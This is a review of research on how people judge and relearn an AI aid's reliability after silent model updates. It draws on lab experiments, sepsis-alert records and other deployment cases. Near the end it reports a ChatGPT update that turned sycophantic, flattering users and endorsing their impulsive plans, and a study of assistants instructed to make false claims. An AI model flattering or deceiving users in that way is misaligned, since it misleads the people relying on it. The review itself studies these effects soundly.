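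Adding a confidence score might not have helped the participants. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an aid reported its confidence for each case, and people followed it less when that confidence was low. They rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and gained nothing overall.

### Classifying ships with a changing aid

Jack Hutchinson and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind, which they published in 2022 in *The Perception of Automation Reliability and Acceptance of Automated Advice* and *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*. Strickland and colleagues later used the data from 240 participants, all students, to compare models of learning. The students saw ships as white circles on a map of the sea and used a set of rules to sort each ship into one of six classes. The aid then gave its own classification,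 which they could accept or reject. After each ship, the screen showed the right answer, and the students used a slider to estimate how likely the aid was to be right about the next one.

The aid's reliability changed at fixed, unannounced points. In one group it fell from 90% to 75%, and in another it alternated between 95% and 55%. In three more groups it dropped from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% and later recovered. On average, participants' estimates moved towards the new reliability after a change, but lagged behind and did not fully reach it. The estimates also depended heavily on the latest outcome, rising after a right answer and falling after a wrong one even when the aid's reliability was constant.

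The two-rate delta rule, with its slow and fast estimates, fitted participants' answers best in seven of the eight groups. The exception was the group whose aid began at 55%, where the result depended on one participant with unusual answers. A rule with one learning rate fitted fairly well, but it could not reproduce both the large jumps after single outcomes and the slow movement over many ships.

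The two learning rates were typically about 0.03 and 0.35, so the slow estimate takes about 23 outcomes to move halfway to a new reliability, and the fast one takes about 1.6. The table converts each group's average rates in the same way. Each phase lasted 40 ships, except that the last phase lasted 80 in groups with two or three phases. The aid in the fifth row stayed at 75% for all 160 ships.

| Aid's reliability in successive phases | Outcomes for the slow estimate to cover half a gap | Outcomes for the fast estimate | Participants who did not update |
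|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 75% | 23 | 1.6 | 21% |
| 60%, 75% | 23 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 95%, 55%, 95%, 55% | 23 | 1.6 | 7% |
| 55%, 95%, 55%, 95% | 69 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 75% throughout | 69 | 1.2 | 13% |
| 90%, 30%, 90% | 17 | 1.9 | 4% |
| 90%, 50%, 90% | 34 | 5.9 | 26% |
| 90%, 70%, 90% | 69 | 2.9 | 47% |

The differences between groups in learning speed are uncertain. Strickland and colleagues found no reliable differences in either rate, and they report the slow rates to two decimal places, so a half-life of 69 outcomes could be anything from 46 to well over 100.

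A slow learning rate is enough to explain why estimates fell short. In the group whose aid began at 95%, the average starting estimate was 74%. With a learning rate of 0.03, the slow estimate would be about 89% after the first 40 ships, 65% after the next 40, then 86% and 64%. Each phase would end before the estimate caught up, leaving it six to ten points away from the aid's actual reliability.

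Some of the shortfall may have causes other than slow learning. The slider returned to 50% before every answer, which could have pulled all estimates towards the middle. People also often underestimate an imperfect aid, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and take each error too seriously. In the three groups with a temporary drop, the experimenters told participants at the start that the aid had been right 90% of the time, yet the fitted starting estimates averaged only 77% to 84%. A user who underrates a good aid from the start makes the same error as one who still distrusts it because it used to be worse. An experiment can separate the two only by measuring what each person believed just before the change.

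### People who did not update

A constant estimate with random noise best described some participants. The last column of the table shows how common they were among the 83% of participants for whom one model clearly beat the others. Strickland and colleagues give the range as 7% to 47% in their text, but their own table has 4% for the drop to 30%.

In the three groups with a temporary drop, the share rises as the drop gets smaller. The percentages correspond to about one person in 23 when reliability fell to 30%, six in 23 when it fell to 50%, and nine in 19 when it fell to 70%. The groups are small, but the difference between the first and the last is too large for chance alone to explain. Many people may not notice a fall of 20 points, which an update could easily cause, even when they see every outcome and have to state the aid's reliability after each one.

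However, the comparison method probably exaggerates the share of participants who did not adjust. It penalises a learning rule for its extra parameters, so it selects a constant estimate unless the rule predicts participants' estimates clearly better. After a small drop, there is little movement to predict. With the average starting estimate and slow rate for that group, the slow estimate would have fallen by about four points before the aid recovered, and a participant who adjusted that little could easily be classified as not adjusting. Ignoring the drop was also a small mistake in this experiment, since an estimate of 90% was correct for 120 of the 160 ships.

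Participants who did update did so in different ways. When the aid's reliability alternated between 95% and 55%, starting at 95%, the change-point learner, which revises its estimate in occasional large steps, and the two-rate rule were each the best model for 37% of participants. Those best described by the change-point learner reacted little to the latest outcome but still followed longer trends. The static Bayesian learner, which slows down in proportion to its experience, was the best model for at most 9% of participants in any group, which is encouraging given the concern about stale mappings. But no participant saw more than 160 outcomes, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that experts with long experience may stop revising their estimates until something goes noticeably wrong.

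### Trust ratings that stay the same

In the ship experiments, participants gave a probability. Many researchers instead ask how much a person trusts the aid, or record how often she follows it, and these two measures can give different results. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured both in the same people. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, with the two colours in a ratio of 51 to 49. They gave an answer, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants were never told which answers were right. Holland and colleagues analysed 80 of the 139 participants, excluding those whose first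 answers were little better than guesses.

Every ten images, participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the aid. Their ratings did not change reliably in either group. Holland and colleagues measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the aid's answer. Reliance rose by about two points per block in the group with the improving aid and fell by about three in the other group. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, but neither trend was significant by itself.

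Over the whole session, reliance changed by 10 to 15 points while the aid's reliability changed by 50. When they disagreed, a participant who was right 70% of the time and equally sure of all her answers should never have switched to the aid's answer while it was right less than 70% of the time, and should always have switched once it was right more often than that.

Even this small change may not have required any learning. When an aid is always right, it disagrees with a participant only when she is wrong, and people are usually less sure of their wrong answers. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time. When the aid contradicts her, she switches from 60% of her wrong answers and 45% of her right ones, regardless of how reliable the aid is. While the aid is guessing, 70% of the disagreements concern answers she got right, and she switches in about half of all disagreements. Once the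 aid is perfect, every disagreement concerns a wrong answer, and she switches in 60%. Her reliance rises by ten points without any learning about the aid, which is about as much as it rose in the experiment.

Participants' one clue to the aid's reliability was how often it agreed with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found in three randomised experiments that people use agreement to decide how much to rely on a model. Agreement is a weak clue when the user is often wrong. If a user is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, agreement rises only from 50% to 70% as the aid goes from guessing to perfect.

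Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the design with 80 people who saw the right answer after every image. Even with this feedback, their trust did not follow the aid's reliability. Participants who started with a perfect aid trusted it more than those who started with a guessing one, and they still trusted it more at the end, when their own aid was guessing.

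Participants' accuracy, by contrast, rose and fell with the aid's reliability. Holland and Neyedli infer that people kept relying on the aid and had perhaps become complacent. The first inference is sound, but the accuracy figures cannot show whether people came to rely on the aid more or less. Someone who is right 70% of the time and sides with the aid in half of their disagreements will be right 60% of the time with an aid that guesses at random and 85% with a perfect one, even if she uses both in the same way.

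The earlier *Trust with Increasing and Decreasing Reliability* (Rittenberg and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design but without feedback. According to Holland and colleagues' description, trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid became more reliable. In other settings, trust ratings do reflect reliability. Participants in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, for example, trusted a high-reliability aid more than a low-reliability one.

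### What to measure

The participants' trust ratings suggest that they never noticed the aid had changed, but their reliance on it suggests that some of them did. This makes it hard to say whether their knowledge of the aid was out of date.

Trust ratings measure staleness less well than probability estimates do, because they cannot be compared directly with the aid's accuracy. Someone who rates her trust at 70 out of 100 may not think the aid is right 70% of the time. She may know that it has become worse and still find it worth consulting. Holland and Neyedli's participants got as much feedback per case as the students in the ship experiments, whose probability estimates moved with every change in the aid. The wording of the question is a likely reason for the difference in results, though the tasks and participants also differed. A hospital that surveys its clinicians' trust before and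 after an update may find no change even if they have all adjusted to the new model.

How much clinicians rely on an aid affects patients directly, but it depends on more than what they believe about the aid. A clinician who is right 60% of the time on her own has no reason to rely less on an aid when its accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, even if she notices the fall. Her behaviour would look the same as that of someone who hadn't noticed. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to record when she follows the aid, how accurate she thinks it is, and how accurate she is without it.

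### Unfamiliar cases

In all the experiments so far, the experimenters set the aid's reliability directly. An aid also becomes less reliable when people use it on cases unlike its training data. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied reliance under *covariate shift*, a kind of distribution shift in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, trained simple models on part of a dataset and asked people to use them on the rest.

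Liu and colleagues trained one model on people aged 25 or over to predict whether a criminal defendant would break the terms of release before trial. They trained another on people aged 26 or over to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Younger defendants were therefore unfamiliar cases. A third model predicted a person's profession from a short biography and was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters. For each task, 1,296 people each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, and half of them saw the model's predictions.

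| Task | Model's accuracy, familiar → unfamiliar cases | Accuracy of people alone, familiar → unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release | 68.4% → 55.0% | 60.9% → 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% → 56.1% | 60.0% → 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% → 76.6% | 63.5% → 68.4% |

The experiment by Liu and colleagues is weak evidence that people notice when an aid is given cases it is likely to get wrong. In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the model about ten points less often on unfamiliar cases, which Liu and colleagues suggest is because participants recognised when the model was likely to be wrong. But agreement also fell among participants who never had the model's help, and they can't have been reacting to it. The model's predictions for young defendants were probably further from what people would have said anyway. In the reoffending task, agreement fell significantly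 in only one of the three groups that saw the predictions.

People agreed with the model slightly more often on short biographies than on long ones, although the model was less accurate on the short ones. Liu and colleagues think the short texts made participants less sure of themselves. If so, the participants' doubts were misplaced, since people working alone did better on the short biographies than on the long ones. A shift in the cases can thus change users' confidence in their own judgement, and so how much they rely on the aid, even if their opinion of it stays the same.

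Participants also had little to gain from noticing that the model had become less accurate. On unfamiliar cases, it was still more accurate than people alone in two of the tasks and less than a point behind them in the third, so someone who followed it on every case would have lost almost nothing. A better test would change the model from clearly more accurate than its users to clearly less accurate.

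### Moving the same AI to a new task

Chatbot users often cause such a shift themselves by giving the chatbot a different task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) report the experiment whose data they reanalysed in *The Belief Update Gate*. The 240 participants did three tasks in random order, with ten trials of each. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about images. On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and gave their estimate.

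For every ten points by which a participant's estimate was higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was three to four points higher. This link remained when Biswas and colleagues allowed each participant a different average level, to account for people who rate everything highly. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task also predicted the next starting estimate, but only when the statistical model left out participants' stated beliefs. Because the order of tasks was random, this second result suggests that people carried their experience over from one task to the next.

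Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. A user who finds that an assistant is bad at grammar, and who hasn't been told that its abilities vary independently, has some reason to expect less of its travel plans.

Participants dropped more than half of what they had come to believe as soon as the task changed, before they had seen any outcomes in the new one, perhaps because the change was a cue that their experience might no longer apply. A user who asks the same kinds of question before and after a silent update has no such cue, and will presumably start with the same beliefs about the new model that she held about the old one.

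As in the reanalysis, participants' estimates moved within each task by about half as much as Bayes' rule required. The required change depends on how much evidence a participant treats her starting estimate as resting on, so Biswas and colleagues asked participants before each task how they would revise their estimate after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who says she would hardly change her estimate must be treating it as if it rested on many earlier answers. Suppose a participant starts with an estimate of 90% that carries the weight of ten answers, and the AI then gets three of its next ten right. Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 60%, but a participant who moved half as far would still be at 75%.

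This benchmark is the static Bayesian learner, which assumes that the AI's accuracy within a task never changes. That assumption held in the experiment. It would be false after a silent update, and a user who allowed for that possibility would have to revise their estimate of the AI's accuracy even faster than the benchmark does.

Participants' beliefs about the AI affected how often they let it answer, but only weakly. The published coefficients imply that someone who delegates 70% of her questions would still delegate about 58% after her estimate of the AI's accuracy fell by 30 points. Confidence in their own ability made people delegate less, whatever they believed about the AI. A supplier who tracks only how often users accept a product's answers would therefore underestimate changes in what users believe about it.

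### How fast people relearn

The ship experiments and the three-task experiment all asked for probabilities, and they give similar learning speeds. With a slow learning rate of 0.03, the students who classified ships would cover about 26% of a gap in ten outcomes. Biswas and colleagues' participants would cover about 33% if their initial opinion carried the weight of five answers, 25% if it carried the weight of ten, and 17% if it carried the weight of twenty. Trust ratings and agreement with a model cannot be converted into a speed this way.

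If the clinician learned at the students' slow rate, she would react long after the evidence allowed it. Suppose answers scored 90% are now right 60% of the time, she is right 70% of the time herself, and she learns the outcomes of two such answers a day. Her estimate of their accuracy would fall below 70% after about 36 outcomes, or 18 working days, compared with about five days for the ideal observer. A run of errors could switch her to her fast estimate earlier, but only briefly.

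This assumes that she keeps a separate count for the 90% answers, which nobody in these experiments had to do. If she notices only how often the aid is right overall, the change will be much harder to detect. Suppose one answer in five has a score of 90%, and the aid used to be right 80% of the time overall. If the reliability of the 90% answers falls from 90% to 60%, overall reliability falls to 74%. Even an ideal observer would need about 285 outcomes to be as sure of this smaller drop, which would take nearly six weeks at ten outcomes a day over all scores. The ship experiments suggest that many people would never react to it, since nearly half of those with a clear result in the smallest-drop group did not visibly react to a fall more than three times as large.

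All these speeds are probably higher than they would be in clinical practice, because the students got frequent feedback. They saw the right answer immediately after every ship and then had to say how reliable the aid was, which kept them thinking about it. Clinicians learn some outcomes weeks later and others never, and no one asks them to estimate the aid's reliability. A clinician is also more likely to forget the aid's score after a long delay, and without the score she can't learn from the outcome what the scores mean.

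Participants saw at most 40 outcomes before the first change, so they had little earlier experience to outweigh, and the speed at which they adjusted is weak evidence of how quickly someone who has used an aid for a year would adjust. Several groups also went through more than one change within an hour or so, which may have taught them to expect another. Short sessions can also make learning look less complete than it would eventually be. At a learning rate of 0.03, a person needs about 76 outcomes to close 90% of the gap between their estimate and the aid's actual reliability, and most phases lasted only 40. Estimates that had not caught up by the end of a phase might have done so with another hour of practice.

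The students also had only one task. Strickland and colleagues expect that people doing several tasks at once will sometimes stop tracking the aid's reliability when they are busy and go by their earlier opinion of it. A radiologist with many images to read has the same reason to put off revising her opinion, and she is likely to rely on the aid most when she is busiest.

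## Experiments on noticing that a model has been replaced

A user who never learns whether an AI's answers were right may still notice that the AI has changed, because a new model may return fewer results, give different reasons or contradict her more often. She may also identify what has changed (for example, that answers given with 90% confidence are now wrong more often) and adjust how much she relies on the AI. She can do one of these three things without the others.

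*Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies of deployed models that changed substantially, often without the supplier telling users. The experiments below test whether people notice a new model and how they respond. None deliberately changed the calibration of a confidence score.

### Telling two face-recognition models apart

Civil War Photo Sleuth is a website for identifying people in photographs from the American Civil War. A face-recognition model compares an unidentified portrait with the site's collection and lists similar faces, each with a confidence score. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, copied the site's search page for an online experiment with 252 people. Each person did eight searches, and each search used one of two Microsoft models, from 2017 or 2021, chosen at random.

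Participants compared at least three results with the portrait, decided which showed the same person, and rated the model's accuracy from −100 to 100. From the second search on, they also said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. Nobody told them whether their answers were right.

The two models performed very differently on the 20 portraits in the experiment. The last three rows of the table come from adding up the paper's results for each portrait.

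| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of results | 378 | 20 |
| Average share of a portrait's known matches in the list | 54% | 76% |
| Portraits with at least one match in the list | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Share of all listed results that were matches | 0.4% | 9% |
| Median confidence score of a match | 65% | 80% |

Participants in Mohanty and colleagues' study were right in only 48.87% of their 1,764 comparisons. They recognised 56.98% of the changes, and when the model had stayed the same, they said so 38.38% of the time. The researchers had expected people to notice the changes, partly because users of other AI products had complained publicly after updates.

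Participants answered "changed" in 57% of comparisons where the model had changed and 62% where it hadn't. The difference is in the wrong direction and small enough to be chance, so there is no sign that they could tell the models apart. They were therefore right in 57% of the cases with a change and 38% of those without one, which the paper interprets as a sign that people were better at identifying changes than at recognising when nothing had changed. A simpler explanation is that they tended to answer "changed", which they did in 59% of all comparisons. Someone who gave that answer at random 59% of the time would be right in about 59% of the cases with a change and 41% of those without one, which is close to the actual result.

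### Why the participants' clue failed

The comparison screen showed the delay, number of results and participant's own accuracy rating for both searches. Only the ratings predicted whether people thought the model had changed. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that a larger difference in ratings made people more likely to say "changed", although in their methods section they interpret the same coefficient in the opposite direction.

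Participants ignored better clues than the ones they used. In two of the four experimental groups, one model always took 12 seconds and the other took 3 to 5. The number of results was useful in every group. Attributing lists of more than 20 results to one model and shorter lists to the other would have been correct in nearly eight comparisons out of ten.

Accuracy was a poor clue because it also depended on the portrait. Suppose a participant recognises every match and says "changed" whenever only one of two consecutive searches finds a match. If the old model finds matches for 12 of 20 portraits and the new one for 16, she would say "changed" after 44% of the real changes, but also 48% of the time when the old model did both searches and 32% when the new one did. A clinician faces the same problem when an aid makes more mistakes during a week of difficult X-rays.

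People still rated the new model higher, at 34 compared with 18 for the old one. Each result that a participant marked as another view of the same person raised the rating by about 24 points on average, whether or not the match was real. Participants therefore noticed some of the difference in quality, but did not recognise that it came from a different model.

### Changes in behaviour

Participants behaved differently depending on which model they had, even though they could not tell which one it was. With the new model they spent 17 seconds less on each search and scrolled through about 12 fewer results. Much of this difference does not require participants to have learned anything about the model, because a list of 20 results takes less time to read than a list of 378. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference. Participants who believed it scrolled through two more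 results than the others but spent no more time and made no more comparisons.

Participants also gained from the new model without knowing they had it. Mohanty and colleagues call the gain minimal, because people found 63% of the matches in the new model's lists and 56% of those in the old model's. This measure excludes matches missing from the lists, and the new model missed fewer. Multiplying the share of listed matches that participants found by the share of known matches that the model listed gives a rough estimate of the share of all known matches found, which rises from 30% with the old model to 48% with the new one.

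The confidence scores also changed meaning, although the experiment was not designed to test this. With the old model, 5 of the 29 matches scored above 74%, compared with 33 of 36 with the new one. A user who had learned from the old model to examine faces scored at 60% would waste time doing so with the new one. Participants in the experiment could not carry over old habits in this way, because the model changed at random from search to search and they had no time to learn what either model's scores meant. The experiment also did not record what participants believed about the scores.

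### Experienced users who knew about the update

In April 2023, the website added the new model and let users switch between the two. Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users to investigate ten photographs each over two weeks and to keep a diary. These users knew one model was new, but not how it differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both together for 19.

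Participants gave conflicting explanations of the difference. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one used more of the face, including the beard and chin. Two thought the old model used hats, and one suspected the new model read words written on the photographs. Two thought the old model was slower, although both models took equally long, and one of them attributed this to its longer lists.

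One user called the old model more accurate and complained that at least a quarter of the new model's results looked nothing like the portrait. But more than 99% of the old model's results on the experiment's portraits were wrong. People probably miss errors in long lists because few read to the end, and another user reported giving up after about 50 results. An update that removes bad answers can therefore make the remaining bad answers easier to notice.

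These users had experience with the old model, knew about the new one and could run both on the same photograph, advantages that users of a silently updated product lack. They still could not agree on what had changed. None of the theories in the paper's summary concerns the confidence scores, but the diary asked which model was more useful and why, not what a score of 70% meant. The study had only ten volunteers, so it shows that such disagreements occur but not how common they are.

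### Explanations that change while the advice stays the same

A user may also notice an update because the model's explanations change. Wang and Yin (2023) tested this in three experiments in *Watch Out for Updates*. Participants judged 30 cases with a model's help, either deciding whether a mushroom was poisonous or predicting whether a borrower would default on a loan. With each answer, the model showed the two features that contributed most to it, such as a borrower's income and credit score.

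After 15 cases, participants got a message that the model was being updated. One group then saw the same explanations they would have seen before the update. For the second group, about half of the features in the explanations changed, and for the third group, nearly all of them did. All three groups saw the same cases and the same advice, and nobody learned which answers were right.

Before the update, three questions tested whether participants had learned which features led to which answers. Only 27% to 29% answered all three correctly, and they noticed the change most clearly. Among them, in the first loan experiment, those whose explanations had changed almost completely rated the change about one standard deviation higher than those whose explanations had stayed the same. Among participants who got any of the questions wrong, the ratings of these two groups did not reliably differ.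 People can't notice that a model has departed from a pattern they never learned. Presumably they also can't notice that the accuracy behind a confidence score has changed if they never learned how accurate it was.

The table compares participants whose explanations changed almost completely with those whose explanations stayed the same.

| Task | People | New explanations | Stated satisfaction | Following the advice |
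|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 361 | hard for a layperson to judge | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Loans, first experiment | 394 | more sensible than the old ones | 0.38 standard deviations higher | no reliable difference |
| Loans, second experiment | 412 | less sensible than the old ones | 0.39 standard deviations lower | no reliable difference |

Stated trust moved in the same directions as satisfaction, but by less. The result shows that people's opinion of a model can change without affecting how often they follow its advice. It doesn't show that they would keep following advice that had become worse, because the advice was equally good in all three groups and participants were right to treat it the same way.

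Among participants who had learned the old pattern, those who saw a larger change in the explanations were more likely to think, wrongly, that the model had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements. If so, telling users only that a model is new could raise their trust in it for no good reason.

### Agreement in place of outcomes

Lu and Yin tested how agreement with a model affects people's reliance on it when they never see outcomes. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. In the first experiment, 301 people worked on 20 cases where most people feel sure of their answer. Three models were each right on 70% of these cases but matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Everyone then got identical advice on ten cases where most people feel unsure.

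When the advice on those ten cases contradicted their first answer, people whose model had always matched the majority switched to the advice more often than people whose model had matched the majority 40% of the time, by about half a standard deviation. The first group also thought their model was more accurate, although all three models were equally good. An update that makes a model agree with its users more often could therefore make them rely on it more without improving it.

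In a second experiment, 466 participants learned after the first 20 cases that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Their reliance on the model then depended on this figure, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer had a reliable effect. An up-to-date accuracy figure corrects misplaced trust, but one from before a silent update might lead users to disregard new disagreements with the model that should make them suspicious.

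The third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about made people rely on it less if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it, but had no reliable effect if they had mostly felt unsure when they agreed. Novices, who feel unsure about most cases, may therefore ignore the best evidence they have that a model has become worse.

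When people take advice, they seem to respond to more than how often the adviser agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes an experiment that varied advisers' accuracy and their agreement with participants separately. Without feedback, participants' stated trust followed agreement and not accuracy. But how much the advice changed their confidence in their own answers depended on both, perhaps because agreement counts for more when a person is already fairly sure.

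### When agreement reveals a change in calibration

How much agreement can reveal depends on the user's own accuracy. Suppose each question has two possible answers, she is right with probability p, and answers with a certain confidence score are right with probability g. If her mistakes are independent of the model's, they agree with probability

p · g + (1 − p) · (1 − g) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) · g

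When g changes, agreement therefore changes by 2p − 1 times as much. The table shows what happens when the accuracy of answers given with 90% confidence falls to 60%. The last column gives the number of these answers an ideal observer needs to reach odds of 20 to 1 that accuracy has fallen, if she starts at even odds and knows what change to look for.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement before | Agreement after | Answers needed |
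|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 60% | 10 |
| 95% | 86% | 59% | 14 |
| 80% | 74% | 56% | 40 |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | 98 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

An expert can sometimes detect a change faster by checking how often she agrees with the aid than by waiting for outcomes. A clinician who learns one outcome in four needs about 40 answers scored 90% to detect this fall in accuracy from outcomes alone. If she is right 95% of the time herself, she could detect it from agreement after 14 such answers, without waiting for patients to return. But she has to read each X-ray herself before she looks at the aid's answer. The clinician who quickly signs off the 90% readings no longer does this for the answers she trusts most.

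Agreement is least useful for judging a model on the cases where the user most needs help. When she is guessing, her accuracy p is 50%, and she will agree with a good model as often as with a bad one. So an update that makes the model worse only on difficult cases could go unnoticed indefinitely.

Agreement is also misleading when the user and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose a user gets 70 of 100 cases right, and the old model makes ten mistakes, all on cases that she gets right. They agree on 60 cases. The new model makes 40 mistakes, including all 30 of hers. They now agree on 90 cases, although the model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60%. If she judges the model by agreement, she will trust it more after the update. A developer could cause a milder version of this by training a model on the judgements of people who tend to make the same mistakes as she does.

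Some updates change a model's confidence scores but not its answers. A user's overall rate of agreement with the model then stays the same, so it can't reveal the change. She would have to notice that the model now reports 90% confidence in more of the answers she disagrees with, which means keeping a separate count for each score. Lu and Yin's experiments don't show whether people can do this, because the models in them showed no confidence scores.

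### Noticing, identifying and adjusting

The participants in the face-recognition experiment used the new model differently and rated it higher, but did not notice that it was a different model. The diarists knew they had a new model but could not agree on what had changed. *You've Changed* (2025) presents an automatic test that can detect that a supplier has modified a language model but cannot show whether the modification caused a change in a product built on it.

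People can also think less of an AI without relying on it less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some assistants were instructed to make false claims. Participants who got no feedback relied on these assistants as much as on helpful ones, even though they rated them as less persuasive and more deceptive. Participants' estimates of how often an assistant was wrong differed between the two kinds only when feedback confirmed the errors. This resembles a silent update that makes a model worse, except that these participants had never used a better version of the same assistant.

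A user with outcome feedback can relearn what a confidence score means without noticing that the model has changed. Under the delta rule, for example, each mistake lowers her estimate of the score's accuracy, regardless of what she thinks caused it. Noticing helps mainly because it gives her a reason to disregard old outcomes. Even a static Bayesian learner who knows that the model is new and starts again will typically be within about 15 percentage points of the true accuracy after only ten outcomes.

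Starting a new record helps only if the model has changed. Participants in the face-recognition experiment said "changed" so often that a user who started a new record each time would keep it for fewer than two searches on average. The experiment's design encouraged this answer, because participants were asked about a change after every search and the model had changed in more than half of the comparisons. Outside the laboratory, updates are much rarer and nobody asks users about them, so users may instead not consider that the model might have changed.

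## Records from deployed systems

Some records of deployed systems show who noticed a change, how long it took and what revealed it. They come from a hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts, AI companies that explained why their products had got worse, and outside researchers who test commercial models. None of these sources recorded how often users expected the system to be right at a given confidence score, so they are only weak evidence about how users relearn what a score means.

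### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The model alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused these alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many.

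In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
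| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

On a ward with 30 patients, this is a rise from about three alerts a day to more than six. Nurses could notice that without knowing which patients turned out to have sepsis. They reported it, and the hospital's clinical AI committee then switched the model off. Neither published account of the case mentions an automatic monitor that warned anyone before the nurses did.

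The number of alerts does not show whether their meaning had changed. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If all the patients who set off alerts had stayed while a third of the others left, the share with an alert would have risen from 9% to 13% without any new alerts. The further rise to 21% required additional alerts, but those may have been right as often as the earlier ones. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy.

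Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, are more definite, calling the alerts spurious and writing that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, presumably because many more fevers now had a viral cause. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off, so they knew the case well, but their letter gives no accuracy figures. The alerts probably became less reliable, but the published numbers show only that there were more of them.

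The nurses may also have been reacting to their workload. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts disrupt care when a hospital is short of staff. A rise in alerts is a good reason to check a model's accuracy, as the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* also recommends, but the rise alone does not show whether the model has become less accurate.

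### Errors that staff do not see

DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a study of almost 40,000 hospitalizations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019, in which the same model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Researchers found the missed cases by comparing the model's scores with patients' records. The study covers a single period, so it does not show that the model had changed. But if a model did start to miss more cases, nurses would see no extra alerts that might prompt them to complain.

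Researchers also found most of the slower changes listed in Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* by studying stored data. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its data software, because the new program recorded identical measurements differently. Risk scores for heart disease in England became miscalibrated over several years, most likely because more people were taking statins. When US insurers switched to a new system of diagnostic codes, the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%, which would change the inputs of any model that relies on those codes.

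In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues divide the work of catching such changes between a governing committee, which monitors accuracy and calibration, and clinicians, who report models that begin to overpredict or underpredict risk. Clinicians can do this when the predictions clash with what they see at the bedside. For the heart-disease scores, however, a doctor would have had to notice that somewhat fewer than one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% were having heart attacks. Few doctors follow enough patients with similar scores for long enough to see that, so the committee is much better placed to detect it.

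Well-documented cases like Michigan's are rare. According to *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, researchers have evaluated most clinical models only on past data and know little about how the models perform in live use.

### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

Developers of language models have published more detailed accounts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

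Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the problem during the weekend. According to VentureBeat (2025), the company issued its statement late on 29 April, after widespread user complaints.

This change was easy to notice because the flattery appeared in answers to almost any idea, and users could recognise it without checking whether an answer was right. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a tiny fraction of them would produce many complaints. A change in how often answers given with 90% confidence are right would be harder to notice in most conversations, because users would have to check the answers and remember the scores.

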